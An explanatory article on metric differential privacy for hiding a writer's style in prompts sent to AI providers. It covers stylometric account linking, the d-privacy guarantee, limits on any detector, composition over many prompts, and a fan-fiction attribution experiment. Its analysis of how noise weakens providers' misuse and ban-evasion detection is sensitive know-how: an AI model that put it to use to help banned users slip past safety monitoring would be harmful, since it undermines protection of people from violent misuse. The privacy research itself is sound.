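# Hiding writing style in AI prompts with metric differential privacy, and the effect on misuse detection

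## What a prompt reveals about its writer, and why providers and users care

Metric differential privacy is a mathematical guarantee that random noise added to data makes inputs that are close together hard to tell apart, while distant ones stay distinguishable. For text, "close" usually means close in meaning, so a program that satisfies the guarantee can obscure who wrote a document and still leave its topic readable. Such a program can be applied to prompts, the texts people send to AI models such as ChatGPT or Claude. The company that runs a hosted model (the provider) receives every prompt in readable form, and a prompt carries traces of its author. Prompt obfuscation means changing a prompt before sending it so that it reveals less about its author or subject. This protects users from being recognised, including the few whom the provider has good reason to identify.

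In June 2025, automated systems at OpenAI, the provider of ChatGPT, flagged an account for "gun violence activity and planning", according to one of the lawsuits covered in *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (Bond, 2026). OpenAI banned the account. In February 2026 its owner, aged 18, killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, six of them at a school, according to the authorities. OpenAI discovered that the killer had used a second account only after the killer's name became public, according to a letter to Canada's AI minister from O'Leary (2026), the company's vice president of global policy. She added that OpenAI already had a system for spotting banned people who come back, and she promised a better one. Account linking, which means concluding that two accounts belong to the same person, failed in this case.

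It is disputed how hard it should have been to link the two accounts. The plaintiffs point to an OpenAI help article that, according to Mother Jones' *Victims Allege OpenAI Is Responsible for Mass Shooting* (2026), explained how to re-register "immediately" with another email address. Futurism reads O'Leary's letter as an admission that the second account carried the user's real name, though she did not put it that way. If that reading is right, comparing names would have been enough, without studying the prompts. A more careful person would have changed the name, email address and payment card, so the writing would be much of what was left to compare.

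An employee who has found fraud at work and asks the same chatbot how to report it has a better reason to hide. Whistleblowers do use chatbots this way, and several came to The Signals Network, an organisation that supports them, because ChatGPT had recommended it. In *Whistleblowers, Stop Talking to Generative AI Chatbots*, its executive director, Halgand-Mishra, tells whistleblowers to avoid chatbots altogether, partly because courts have begun ordering people and companies to hand over chatbot conversations. An employer in a lawsuit could ask for a whistleblower's. If the employee uses an account with no name on it, their anonymity depends on whether the provider can recognise a writer, just as the ban did.

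### What reaches the provider

An ordinary user gives a provider plenty of identifying information besides their writing style. OpenAI's *Europe privacy policy* (2026) lists names, contact details, dates of birth, payment information, the IP address (the number that identifies an internet connection), the browser, the device and its approximate location, as well as prompts and uploaded files. Since July 2026, Anthropic, the provider of Claude, has told consumer users that it may ask them to confirm their age or identity (*Updates to our Privacy Policy*, 2026).

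An anonymising proxy, which forwards prompts to the provider without the user's identity, removes most of this. The prompts then seem to come from the proxy. The search company DuckDuckGo runs one called Duck.ai. Its *Duck.ai Privacy Policy and Terms of Service* promises to remove all metadata containing personal information, and adds that even if a prompt includes personal details, "no one can tell" whether the person they describe or somebody else submitted it. But the proxy still passes on the words of the prompt because, as DuckDuckGo's *Do any of these providers see my prompts?* explains, the model providers need to see a prompt to answer it.

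In principle, a model can process a prompt without exposing it to the provider, either by computing on encrypted text or by running inside sealed hardware that its operator cannot inspect. In *Can Prompt Anonymity Protect Your Identity From LLM Providers?*, Pham, Sheils and colleagues (2026) consider these methods either too expensive for normal use or too restricted to particular models and providers. Proxies are popular because they work with nearly any model, but the provider can read everything sent through them.

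Readable text can identify a person even without stylometry. In 2025 a US investigator was chatting undercover with the suspected administrator of several child-abuse sites, who described using ChatGPT and shared specific prompts and responses. The government then used a warrant to ask OpenAI who had entered them. Pfefferkorn (2025), in *Eight (or so) Questions to Ask about the ChatGPT Warrant*, reports that this was the first known federal warrant of its kind and that OpenAI apparently complied. Matching exact words makes an error very unlikely, but it requires that somebody already has a copy of the conversation. If the prompts had gone through a proxy, the search would have identified only the proxy's account. To get further, the provider would have had to compare the prompts with other things the same person had written.

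### Recognising a writer

Stylometry is the statistical analysis of writing style, used to infer who wrote a text. Two people might want help with the same broken program. One types "Whilst I've checked the logs, I can't see why it fails." The other types "i checked the logs but cant see why its failing". They are making the same request, but their prompts differ in conjunction, apostrophes, capitalization and verb form, none of which is related to the problem with the program.

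Function words such as "the", "of", "but" and "although" are classic evidence of this sort. They carry little subject matter, everyone needs them, and few people choose them deliberately, yet their relative frequencies vary from writer to writer. Spelling and punctuation habits are rarer but can be more telling. Techdirt's *The Risks Of Anonymity In The Age Of Generative AI* recounts how the journalist John Carreyrou looked at vocabulary, hyphenation mistakes and British spellings when he tried to identify the pseudonymous creator of Bitcoin. His search also shows why such evidence needs caution. He turned to manual methods after finding computerised stylometry unsatisfactory, and the man he eventually named denies being Bitcoin's creator.

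A computer can measure many such habits without knowing any grammar by counting character n-grams, which are runs of *n* consecutive characters. With *n* = 4, "color" contains the runs *colo* and *olor*, while "colour" contains *colo*, *olou* and *lour*. A text with many instances of *olou* probably comes from someone who learned British spelling. The counts also reflect word endings, habitual typos and, because spaces and commas are characters too, punctuation. Pham and colleagues use the 3,072 most common four-character runs in their data and give less weight to those that occur in most conversations. Each conversation becomes a list of 3,072 numbers, and two conversations are similar if their lists, treated as vectors, point in similar directions.

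They also use a neural network that turns a whole conversation into a list of numbers. The list reflects subject matter as well as style, but this hardly matters for the provider's purposes, because an authorship signal is any feature that helps identify a text's writer, including a misplaced comma or a lifelong interest in beekeeping.

What a provider does with these signals depends on what it already has. In attribution it has texts by known people and asks which of them, if any, wrote a new one. Pham and colleagues write the best guess as

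$$\hat{u} = \arg\max_{u \,\in\, \text{known users} \,\cup\, \{\mu\}} \Pr(u \mid \text{anonymous prompt})$$

where $\mu$ stands for "somebody not on the list". That extra option makes the problem *open-set*, and it matters a great deal in practice. A program without it will always name someone, including when the true author has never had an account.

Verification means deciding whether the same person wrote two texts. It suits ban enforcement, where the provider has the banned account's conversations and an investigator wants to know whether a suspicious new account belongs to the same person. A program computes a similarity score, and someone has to choose the threshold above which the texts are treated as the work of one writer. A lower threshold catches more returning users but also wrongly flags more strangers.

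Clustering applies when no authors are known. The provider sorts anonymous conversations into groups, one per writer. The groups are unnamed, but they can still harm a proxy user, since a single conversation that contains a name identifies the rest of its group. However, a thousand conversations form 499,500 pairs, so even a test that wrongly links only one unrelated pair in a thousand would produce roughly 500 false links.

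### A model that names the author

Until recently, this kind of work took custom code and a collection of candidate texts. In April 2026 the journalist Kelsey Piper pasted 125 words of an unpublished draft into Claude Opus 4.7, then a new model, and asked who had written it. The model named her. Her article in The Argument, *I can never talk to an AI anonymously again*, describes how she ruled out the obvious leaks. She had memory switched off and used incognito mode, and she got the same answer through the API, as did a friend on his own computer. She concedes that the draft was the start of a political column, which narrows the field a lot. But the model also identified her from a school progress report, a film review, a college application essay from 15 years earlier and, when given about 500 words, a fantasy novel.

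The blogger Jeff Kaufman repeated the test and reports in *Automated Deanonymization is Here* (jefftk, 2026) that models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all named him from each of three short paragraphs. They all failed on his college application drafts from 2003, although those were much longer.

These anecdotes are about two people who have published an enormous amount under their own names. Piper found that the model could not identify friends of hers who had not, though it did guess other members of the same social circle. Unlike a stranger with a chatbot, a provider need not rely on public writing, because it may hold a private collection of prompts from anyone who has ever used a registered account.

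It is also unclear how much of the recognition depended on style rather than content. One of Kaufman's paragraphs is an email about which way the fans should blow at a dance, and a model trained on text that mentions his work helping to run dances could narrow down the writer from the topic alone. Piper thought the models' explanations for their guesses were often nonsense, so those explanations do not settle the question. In other cases, facts are certainly enough. Schneier (2026), in *LLM-Assisted Deanonymization*, quotes research in which AI agents infer from a handful of comments where someone lives, what they do and what interests them, and then search the web for a match. This is an important limit for the whistleblower, because changing the style of a prompt cannot hide that it describes a meeting only four people attended. A method designed to keep the topic readable is likely to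 keep those details too.

### Privacy from coin flips

Rewriting a prompt by hand or with another model may hide who wrote it, but there is no guarantee of how well. Differential privacy provides such a guarantee by limiting how much a randomised output can reveal about which input produced it.

Randomised response, a survey technique, is a simple example of the idea. A researcher asks employees whether they have ever leaked a confidential document. Each employee flips a coin in private. If the coin lands heads, they tell the truth. If it lands tails, they flip again and answer "yes" for heads and "no" for tails. Someone who has leaked a document therefore says "yes" with probability 3/4, and someone who has not says "yes" with probability 1/4.

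A "yes" is now only weak evidence that someone has leaked something. If one employee in five has, a "yes" from a particular person raises the probability that they did from 20% to about 43%, so they can still plausibly deny it. The researcher can still estimate the overall rate. If a share *p* of employees have leaked something, the expected share of "yes" answers is 1/4 + *p*/2, so if 35% answer "yes", the estimate of *p* is 20%.

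The protection lies in the ratio between 3/4 and 1/4. No answer is more than three times as likely under one truth as under the other. Differential privacy writes this maximum ratio as $e^{\varepsilon}$, where epsilon (ε) is the privacy parameter, and here ε = ln 3, or about 1.1. A smaller epsilon means more noise and stronger protection. In its usual form, which Edemacu and Wu (2024), in *Privacy Preserving Prompt Engineering*, set out along with its variants, the definition concerns a database and a randomised procedure *A* that publishes something computed from it. For any two *neighbouring* databases *D* and *D′*, meaning databases that differ in a single record, and for any set of outputs *O*,

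$$\Pr[A(D) \in O] \le e^{\varepsilon} \, \Pr[A(D') \in O]$$

Under differential privacy, someone who sees the output can hardly tell whether any one person's record was in the database. This description leaves out a small error term that some versions allow.

This suits a census but not a prompt, because a prompt is a single text by a single person, and the recipient wants that text rather than an average over many. If the whole prompt is treated as the record, any two texts are neighbours, and the definition becomes what Edemacu and Wu call local differential privacy, where people add noise to their data before sharing it. Randomised response works this way, and it is fine for a yes-or-no answer. For prompts, it means that any two requests, such as one to fix a spreadsheet and one for advice on reporting fraud, must produce nearly the same distribution of outputs. With a small epsilon, the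 model would receive too little information to identify the request.

Alternatively, one could treat the prompt as a database of words, with two prompts being neighbours if they differ in one word. The output is then useful, but only single words are protected, while style is spread over all of them. If two versions of a prompt differ in *k* words, the permitted ratio grows to $e^{k\varepsilon}$. With ε = 1 and 20 different words, that is about 485 million, which is effectively no protection. Metric differential privacy instead lets the permitted ratio depend on how far apart two texts are, so that only texts close in meaning have to be hard to tell apart.

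### Adversary and defender

The survey analogy fails when a provider needs to know who wrote a prompt, because the researcher never needs to know which employee said "yes".

In the privacy problem, the provider is the adversary. Pham and colleagues model it as "honest-but-curious", meaning that it runs its service faithfully but may try to work out who wrote an anonymous prompt. This is an assumption about what a provider could do, not a claim that any particular company does it. OpenAI promises not to re-identify data it has de-identified, unless the law requires it. A whistleblower may still prefer not to rely on a promise with that exception.

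In the misuse problem, the same company is the defender. OpenAI says it monitors content to prevent misuse and may keep the data of banned accounts to protect its services. After Tumbler Ridge, O'Leary presented better detection of returning users as a safety commitment to the Canadian government. A misuse signal is any evidence a provider uses to detect or trace harmful use, such as the content of a prompt or a payment card. Writing style could be one, but O'Leary did not say whether OpenAI's system uses it.

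If a provider compared the writing in a new conversation with a banned user's old ones, it would be doing the same calculation that Pham and colleagues treat as an attack. The program would work equally well on a whistleblower's conversations, and noise that made the comparison fail would do so in both cases.

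## The guarantee: texts close in meaning become hard to tell apart

Metric differential privacy comes from research on location. Suppose somebody in Paris wants an app to suggest nearby restaurants but does not want the company to know exactly where they are. Ordinary differential privacy fails here for the same reason it fails for prompts. It would hide even whether the user was in Paris or London, so the company could not recommend a restaurant. *Geo-Indistinguishability* (Andrés, Chatzikokolakis and colleagues, 2012) starts from this example and proposes that protection should weaken as the distance between two possible locations grows, so that the company may learn that the user is in Paris but not which street they are on.

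In 2013 the same four researchers, Chatzikokolakis, Andrés and colleagues, in *Broadening the scope of Differential Privacy using metrics*, published the general form of the idea, which they call d-privacy. A randomised program *K* satisfies it if, for every two inputs *x* and *x′* and every set of outputs *Z*,

$$\Pr[K(x) \in Z] \le e^{\varepsilon \, d(x,x')} \, \Pr[K(x') \in Z]$$

Here *x* and *x′* are two inputs the user might want to keep secret, such as two positions or two prompts. *K*(*x*) is the program's random output for *x*, which is all the recipient sees. *Z* can be any set of outputs, such as every point north of the Seine. The function *d* measures how far apart the inputs are, and ε controls how quickly the protection weakens as that distance grows. Since *x* and *x′* can be swapped, the inequality limits the ratio of the two probabilities in both directions.

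Suppose a user picks ε so that the factor $e^{\varepsilon d}$ is 2 for places one kilometre apart. Then no report can be more than twice as likely from one end of a one-kilometre street as from the other. The factor is 1.07 for places 100 metres apart and 1,024 for places ten kilometres apart. Between Paris and London it has more than 100 digits, so the recipient can be practically certain of the city.

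The function *d* must behave like a distance, meaning that it is zero from anything to itself, the same in both directions, and never longer than a detour through a third point. Within those limits, the designer can choose any *d*, and the choice determines what the guarantee protects. If *d* counts the records in which two databases differ, the formula becomes ordinary differential privacy. Treating a prompt as a database of words uses that same distance, so replacing "press" with "media" is as big a change as replacing it with "cooking". *A Decade of Metric Differential Privacy* (Xie, Yu and colleagues, 2025) surveys work with other distances for locations, images and text.

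This freedom makes an epsilon meaningless without its distance. As Andrés and colleagues point out, an epsilon of 0.1 per metre is the same as 100 per kilometre. The coin-flip survey had an epsilon of about 1.1, but we can't tell whether 1.1 for text is better or worse without knowing how far apart the texts are.

### Measuring the distance between texts

The natural way to measure distance between texts is by difference in meaning, as kilometres measure distance between places. *Generalised Differential Privacy for Text Document Processing* (Fernandes, Dras and McIver, 2018) treats a document as a bag of words, which records which words occur and how often, but not their order. It also drops stopwords, such as articles, pronouns and prepositions, so "The President greets the press in Chicago" becomes the bag {President, greets, press, Chicago}.

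This step alone discards a lot of what stylometry relies on, including punctuation, word order and most function words. The two requests for help with the same broken program would become the bags {checked, logs, see, fails} and {checked, logs, see, failing}, if the stopword list includes "whilst" and "cant" without an apostrophe. Fernandes and colleagues drop stopwords for efficiency, though, and their theorem would also hold with the stopwords left in.

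The method compares the remaining words using a word embedding, which represents each word as a list of about 300 numbers. A neural network learns these lists from how people use words in sentences. Each list gives a word's position in a 300-dimensional space, where words with similar meanings lie close together. The distance between two words is the straight-line distance between their positions.

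The Earth Mover's distance extends this from words to documents. It treats a document of *N* words as a pile of earth, with 1/*N* of the earth at each word. Turning one document into another means moving earth from the words of the first to the words of the second. The work of moving each load is its size times the distance it travels, and the Earth Mover's distance *E* is the smallest possible total work.

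If both documents have the same number of words, the cheapest plan never needs to split a word's earth between several destinations. This follows from a theorem by Birkhoff and von Neumann: any plan that splits words is a weighted average of plans that pair whole words, and an average can't be lower than everything that goes into it. So for two bags *b* and *b′* of *N* words each,

$$E(b,b') = \frac{1}{N} \, \min_{\text{pairings}} \, \sum_{i=1}^{N} d(b_i, b'_i)$$

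where $b'_i$ is the partner of $b_i$. In other words, *E* is the average distance between partners under the best pairing.

The paper's example compares two bags of words, {President, greets, press, Chicago} and {Chief, speaks, media, Illinois}. The best pairing matches President with Chief, greets with speaks, press with media, and Chicago with Illinois, and the average distance is 2.816. A third bag, {Chef, breaks, cooking, record}, is 4.121 from the President bag and 3.941 from the Chief bag. The distance therefore groups the documents as a human reader would, but the Chef bag is only 46% further from the President bag than the Chief bag is.

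### From one word to a whole document

Suppose there is already a program that adds noise to a single word and satisfies the guarantee for words. (It moves the word's point a random distance in a random direction and then picks the nearest real word.) The simplest way to protect a document is to run this program separately on each word. Fernandes and colleagues prove that the resulting program *K\** satisfies, for any two documents of *N* words,

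$$\Pr[K^*(b) \in Z] \le e^{\varepsilon N E(b,b')} \, \Pr[K^*(b') \in Z]$$

We can see why by ordering the words in both documents so that partners under the best pairing occupy the same positions. The noise on each word is independent, so the probability of any particular sequence of output words is a product of *N* single-word probabilities. Swapping one word for its partner changes one of these probabilities by a factor of at most $e^{\varepsilon d}$, where *d* is the distance between the two words. When the factors are multiplied, their exponents add up to ε times the total distance between partners, which is *N* times the average distance *E*.

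The recipient sees a bag rather than a sequence, and several sequences can produce the same bag. The inequality holds for each of those sequences with the same factor, so it also holds for the sum of their probabilities, which is the probability of the bag.

For the President and the Chief, ε = 1/16 gives an exponent of 4 × 1/16 × 2.816 = 0.704 and a factor of 2.02. Halving ε to 1/32 halves the exponent to 0.352 and lowers the factor to 1.42. A provider that thought both documents equally likely before seeing the output could then be at most 59% sure of either one afterward.

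*Author Obfuscation using Generalised Differential Privacy* (2018), an earlier version of the work, states the theorem without the *N* in the exponent, although it also defines the distance as an average. Without the *N*, the factor at ε = 1/16 would be 1.19 instead of 2.02, and the discrepancy is much larger for longer texts. For two prompts of 100 words, not counting stopwords, that are also 2.816 apart, the exponent at ε = 1/32 is 8.8 and the factor is about 6,600. Reducing the factor to 1.42 again would take an ε of 1/800.

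Such small epsilons also obscure the topic. At ε = 1/32, the factor between the President and the cooking record is 1.67, barely more than between the President and the Chief. With even odds beforehand, someone guessing whether the noisy words came from the President or the cooking record would be right at most 63% of the time. So the example shows how the formula works, but its epsilon is not realistic. In their own test on fan fiction, Fernandes and colleagues used epsilons between 10 and 30. At ε = 10, the factor for the President and the Chief has 49 digits, so any protection users get at that level doesn't come from this bound.

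### Why a program that ignores style can hide it

Unlike this procedure, most earlier methods looked for an author's habits and removed them, for instance by changing the features that attribution software depends on most. Fernandes and colleagues call the privacy guarantees of many such methods "ad hoc", because the designers aim to raise the error rate of the particular software used for testing. A provider with different software may still identify the author.

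Their own reasoning starts from the documents. Suppose Alice and Bob write about the same thing, and a program turns their texts into outputs that nobody can tell apart by any means. Then nobody can tell from an output which of them wrote the original, because that would distinguish the outputs.

The words "by any means" rest on post-processing, the property that no later computation on a private output can weaken the guarantee. Any program *A* that runs on the noisy words receives only the bag of those words, so it treats a given bag the same way whether it came from Alice's document or Bob's. The probability that *A* reaches a given verdict is a sum over all the bags that could lead to it. Switching from Alice's document to Bob's changes each term by at most the permitted factor, so it changes the sum by at most that factor.

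Stylometry is a case of post-processing. The word embedding contains no information about character n-grams, but a provider could still split the noisy words into n-grams and count them. However, if "colour" and "color" lie close together in the embedding, either spelling in the original produces "colour" in the output with almost the same probability, so the provider learns very little about the author's spelling by counting occurrences of "olou". The same would be true if the provider used a neural network trained on everything the author has published, or a method not yet invented.

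Knowing how the noise works doesn't help the provider either. The calculation behind the guarantee already allows for an attacker who has the source code, so only the random numbers have to stay secret. *Bayesian and Frequentist Semantics for Common Variations of Differential Privacy* (2022) calls this property transparency.

The user's software can post-process the noisy output, by replacing a noisy point with the nearest real word or turning noisy words back into sentences, without any loss of privacy, as long as it doesn't use the original prompt again. If it does, the output can leak any part of the prompt it used. The guarantee covers only the text, not the payment card or anything else that reaches the provider with it.

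### The bound on a detector

Suppose now that a provider builds a detector for a banned user's writing, which either flags a text or doesn't. However complicated the detector is, it divides all possible noisy texts into those that it flags and those that it lets through. Call the flagged ones *Z*. If the banned user writes *b* and an innocent stranger writes *b′*, the probability that *K\**(*b*) lands in *Z* is the detector's true positive rate, and the probability that *K\**(*b′*) does is its false positive rate. The theorem therefore gives

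$$\text{true positive rate} \le e^{\varepsilon N E(b,b')} \times \text{false positive rate}$$

Wasserman and Zhou derived the equivalent result for ordinary differential privacy, as *Bayesian and Frequentist Semantics for Common Variations of Differential Privacy* describes. Their argument also works here because it uses only the inequality.

At a false positive rate of 1%, the detector flags about ten of every 1,000 strangers who wrote *b′*. With a factor of 1.42, it catches the banned user at most 1.42% of the time, while flagging 1% of prompts at random would catch them 1% of the time.

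The bound is an upper limit on what any detector can do, including an ideal one that has the exact probability of each output under each hypothesis. A real detector may do worse because it has to learn the author's habits from limited data. A small factor is therefore good evidence of protection, but when the factor is large, only an experiment can show whether the author is in danger of being identified.

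### Many prompts by the same person

People rarely send a provider just one prompt, and the protection weakens with repeated use. With location data, for example, if someone stays in one place and their phone repeatedly reports it with fresh noise, the reports form a cloud around the true position, and their average is close to that position. *A Predictive Differentially-Private Mechanism for Mobility Traces* (2013) notes that every obfuscation method loses privacy with repeated use, but a formal guarantee has the advantage of making the loss measurable, through what is called composition. Andrés and colleagues show that if a program with parameter ε reports *n* related positions independently, the combined report only satisfies the guarantee with *n*ε.

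A person's prompts can be about different things, but the same writing habits recur in them, like the unchanged position of the stationary phone. When each prompt gets independent noise, the exponents add up. None of these papers works out what this means for recognising an author, but the calculation is simple. If each prompt contributes an exponent of 0.352, as in the four-word example at ε = 1/32, and the provider accepts a false positive rate of 1% for the whole set of prompts, then after ten prompts the exponent is 3.52, the factor is about 34, and the limit on detection is about 34%. After thirteen prompts the limit is 97%. After fourteen the factor is 138, so the limit exceeds 100% and no longer restricts detection.

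A companion limit survives a little longer. Applying the same inequality to the texts that the detector lets through gives

$$\text{true positive rate} \le 1 - \frac{1 - \text{false positive rate}}{e^{s}}$$

where *s* is the total exponent. At fourteen prompts this caps detection at 99.3%, which is of no practical use to anyone trying to hide.

However, adding exponents is too pessimistic, because the full factor of 34 would apply only if all ten outputs pointed as strongly as possible to the same author. Usually some would point the other way and cancel part of the evidence. *The Composition Theorem for Differential Privacy* (Kairouz, Oh and Viswanath, 2013) accounts for this and gives the exact worst-case privacy loss. In that worst case, each prompt acts as one vote for or against the banned user, and with an exponent of 0.352 the vote is correct 58.7% of the time. Even if the banned user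 wrote all ten prompts, all ten votes would point to them only about once in 200 tries. The table compares the simple sum with the exact result, again calculated here for a 1% false positive rate.

| Prompts | Detection limit from adding exponents | Exact worst case |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.42% | 1.42% |
| 5 | 5.8% | 5.8% |
| 10 | 34% | 10% |
| 14 | 99.3% (companion limit) | 14.5% |
| 50 | practically none | 56% |
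| 100 | practically none | about 88% |

Protection doesn't suddenly fail at fourteen prompts. But a hundred prompts could be enough to recognise most returning users, even though each one alone reveals almost nothing. Someone who uses a chatbot for work might send that many in a week or two. Making the worst case at a hundred prompts as good as it is here at one would require far more noise in each prompt, and the topic was already barely recognisable with the noise used here.

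Some of the privacy loss is avoidable. *A Predictive Differentially-Private Mechanism for Mobility Traces* proposes predicting the next position from reports already sent, and drawing fresh noise only if a private test finds the prediction too far off. The simplest equivalent for prompts is to save the noisy version of a prompt and send it again if the user repeats the request. Because the provider already has that version, resending it avoids the additional loss of 0.352 from a fresh draw.

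The calculation also assumes that the provider knows which prompts come from the same person. If a banned user opens a second account, that account groups their new prompts. If an anonymising proxy sends every conversation separately, the provider would have to link the noisy conversations to each other before it could combine the evidence from them, and the noise makes that linking harder.

### What the distance leaves exposed

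The theorem applies only to documents of equal length. Adding noise to each word separately turns a bag of 40 words into another bag of 40 words, which could never have come from a bag of 41. The provider therefore learns exactly how many words were left after stopwords were removed, and the noise does not hide a habit of writing very long prompts. The earlier version of the work by Fernandes and colleagues avoids this by drawing a fixed number of words at random from each document before adding noise. That works for sorting documents by topic, but a prompt could lose an important word.

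Protection between distant topics is weak by design. The detector bound limits how well a detector can tell a banned user from strangers whose prompts are close in meaning, but it hardly restricts what the detector does with everyone else. For example, if a banned user always asks about a rare kind of industrial pump, a detector that flags every prompt about such pumps could catch nearly all of theirs. Its false positive rate across all the provider's users would be tiny, because hardly anyone else asks about these pumps. The detector would still be unable to tell the banned user from the others who do, so the number of people a user is hidden among depends on how many others write about the same thing.

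In the extreme case, a text's content reveals its author because only one person could have written it. Fernandes and colleagues give the example of a first-hand account of breaking the world record for the highest and longest free-fall jump, which only the record holder could have written. Making such a text resemble one about gardening would take so much noise that the output would probably be about neither topic.

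Andrés and colleagues describe the same difficulty for locations. If an adversary already knows that someone is at an airport, and a useful restaurant search has to reveal at least the city, the adversary can work out which airport it is. The noise hides the person's position within the city, as guaranteed, but the adversary still learns where they are. The whistleblower whose prompt describes a meeting of four people faces a similar risk.

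## Adding the noise, and the first test on real authors

The guarantee for documents takes for granted a program that adds suitable noise to a single word. Fernandes and colleagues supply one, called the multidimensional Laplace mechanism. It extends the noise that Andrés and colleagues designed for positions on a map to the 300 dimensions of a word embedding. The full procedure for a document is short:

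1. Remove stopwords, punctuation and capital letters, and treat the rest as a bag of words.
2. Look up each word's position in the embedding.
3. For each word, draw a random length from a Gamma distribution, and a random direction with all directions equally likely.
4. Move the word's position by that length in that direction.
5. Output whichever vocabulary word is nearest to the new position.

To get a random direction in 300 dimensions, Fernandes and colleagues draw 300 independent numbers from a bell curve, treat them as a vector and scale it to length one. Researchers still use this kind of noise on queries to language models, for example in *DP-MIND* (2026).

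The Gamma distribution follows from the probability density that the noise must have. At distance *r* from the original word, this density should be proportional to $e^{-\varepsilon r}$, so that distant points are less likely. For any two words *w* and *w′* and any point *z*, the triangle inequality implies that the distances from *z* to the two words differ by at most *d*(*w*, *w′*). The densities at *z* when starting from *w* and from *w′* therefore differ by a factor of at most $e^{\varepsilon d(w,w')}$, which is the guarantee for single words. Picking the nearest vocabulary word afterwards is post-processing, so it does not weaken this guarantee.

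In 300 dimensions, the amount of space at distance *r* grows like $r^{299}$. Multiplying this by $e^{-\varepsilon r}$ gives the density of the noise length,

$$f(r) = \frac{\varepsilon^{300}}{299!} \, r^{299} e^{-\varepsilon r}$$

which is a Gamma distribution. No single point is likelier than the original word's own position, but hardly any of the space lies close to it, so the noise almost never lands there.

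### When a word changes

The mean length of the noise is 300/ε, which is 30 at ε = 10 and 7.5 at ε = 40. These figures and the probabilities in this part are calculated here from the formula. On a two-dimensional map, the mean would be only 2/ε.

A length of 30 is much larger than the average distance of 4.1 between the words of the President bag and the cooking bag, but the noise is spread over 300 perpendicular directions. The typical shift (standard deviation) along any one of them is √301/ε, or about 1.7 at ε = 10 and 0.4 at ε = 40.

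Asghar, Zhao and colleagues (2024) prove in *d_X-Privacy for Text and the Curse of Dimensionality* that for a rival word to replace the original, the noise must carry the point more than halfway towards the rival, measured along the straight line between the two. Sideways movement doesn't matter, because it takes the point equally far from both.

Suppose a rival word is 4.1 away from the original, so the noise has to move the point a little over 2 towards the rival to make it the closer of the two. At ε = 40 this happens about once in a million draws, and the original usually remains the closest word even with 100,000 such rivals. At ε = 10 each rival has a 12% chance of ending up closer than the original, and with tens of thousands of them at least one nearly always does. At ε = 1 the chance is 45% per rival, so the original has almost no advantage. This fits Fernandes and colleagues' report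 that their text did not change at ε = 40 and was unrecognisable at ε = 1.

There is little middle range in which "President" mostly turns into "Chief" or something similar. When Asghar and colleagues ran the mechanism on 5,000 random words, it almost always returned either the original word or one outside its 100 nearest neighbours. They compare the original word to Hawaii. If someone adds noise to the position of a person in Hawaii, the noisy position usually falls in the Pacific, and the nearest US state is still Hawaii. A person in Kansas would end up in a neighbouring state. In a high-dimensional embedding, nearly every word is as isolated as Hawaii.

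Their measurements for word2vec, the embedding that Fernandes and colleagues used, illustrate this. On average, the noise must move a word 0.76 towards its nearest neighbour before that neighbour becomes closer than the original word. But the nearest neighbour stays closer than the 101st only if the noise moves the word no more than 0.25 in the wrong direction. At ε = 10, where a typical shift is 1.7, the nearest neighbour would be closer than the 101st just 56% of the time. Noise strong enough to replace the original word is therefore too strong to favour its synonyms, and unrelated words far outnumber them.

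In an example with a smaller embedding and ε = 10, Asghar and colleagues start from a sentence about a patient diagnosed with depression. The words "patient", "clinic" and "diagnosed" stay the same, while "depression" becomes "evanston". To address this, they add a step after the nearest-word search. The program picks at random from a ranked list of the found word's neighbours, with the closest most likely, instead of always returning the found word. This produces more synonyms and doesn't reduce privacy, because it uses only the noisy word. However, the step has to be tuned for each embedding, and Fernandes and colleagues ran their experiment before it was available.

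### Fifty authors, two fandoms

To test whether the noise hides authors, Fernandes and colleagues needed many people writing about the same thing. They chose fan fiction, which amateurs write about existing characters, and collected stories from the two largest categories on a big fan fiction site, *Harry Potter* and *Twilight*. One test set had 20 authors and the other had 50, each split evenly between the two categories. The sets were small because the program has to compare every noisy point with every word in the vocabulary. For the same reason, they kept only the most frequent of word2vec's roughly three million entries, 100,000 for the smaller set and 30,000 for the larger one.

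The researchers used the first 2,000 words of each story as the author's known writing and the last 1,000 as an anonymous snippet. After removing stopwords, they shortened all the texts in a set to the same length, which was 420 words for the 20-author set and 402 for the 50-author set. Then they added noise to the snippets and tried to match them with their authors.

The main attack was an attribution method that Koppel, Schler and Argamon published in 2011. It counts character n-grams, compares a random selection of those counts with the same selection from each known text, and repeats this with new selections to see which author matches best. A second, simpler attack picked the known text nearest to the snippet in the word embedding. To check whether the topic survived, the researchers trained fastText, a standard text classifier, to tell *Harry Potter* stories from *Twilight* stories.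 The table gives the number of correct answers.

| ε | 20 authors: n-grams | 20 authors: nearest text | 20 authors: topic | 50 authors: n-grams | 50 authors: nearest text | 50 authors: topic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| no noise | 15 | 12 | 18 | 27 | 19 | 43 |
| 30 | 16 | 8 | 18 | 29 | 19 | 43 |
| 25 | 14 | 8 | 17 | 24 | 17 | 41 |
| 20 | 11 | 5 | 16 | 19 | 12 | 42 |
| 15 | 12 | 2 | 17 | 13 | 9 | 42 |
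| 10 | 11 | 0 | 19 | 10 | 1 | 43 |
| random guessing | 1 | 1 | 10 | 1 | 1 | 25 |

With 50 authors, the n-gram method's correct attributions fell from 27 to 10, while the topic classifier did as well at ε = 10 as without noise. This is the best result in the paper, and the drop is too large to be luck. With 20 authors, the n-gram method fell from 15 to 11, which could easily be luck with so few snippets. It even got one more right at ε = 30 than without noise.

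The smaller set may have been easier, since a weak clue that identifies one author among 20 may not be enough among 50. But the two sets also used different vocabularies, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of the number of authors.

Even in the better result, a fifth of the authors were still identified. Someone who knew only a snippet's category and guessed among the authors in that category would get about two right in either set. The n-gram method got 10 and 11 right, so it was using something more specific than the topic. The nearest-text method did no better than chance at ε = 10.

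### Names that the noise never touched

Fernandes and colleagues suspect that the n-gram method was picking up the names of characters. An author who likes writing about Severus Snape uses his name a lot, and the name wasn't in the program's vocabulary. A word outside the vocabulary has no position in the embedding, so the program leaves it unchanged in the text.

In one of their samples, at ε = 30, "uncle" becomes "grandma" and "felt" becomes "feels", but "hurt" becomes the unrelated "Harrison". At ε = 10, "uncle" becomes "Public_Defender", "grandfather" becomes "Guinness_Book" and "disowned" becomes "ENERGY_STAR". But "pollux", "alphard" and "regulus" are unchanged at every setting. All three are members of the Black family in *Harry Potter*, so a reader could still tell what the story was about after the noise had destroyed nearly everything else.

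Such names were especially useful to an attacker in this set-up because the known text and the snippet came from the beginning and end of the same story, and an obscure character in one is likely to appear in the other. Some of the surviving attributions may therefore have little to do with style. This is only partly reassuring for real users, who also mention the same colleagues and projects across prompts.

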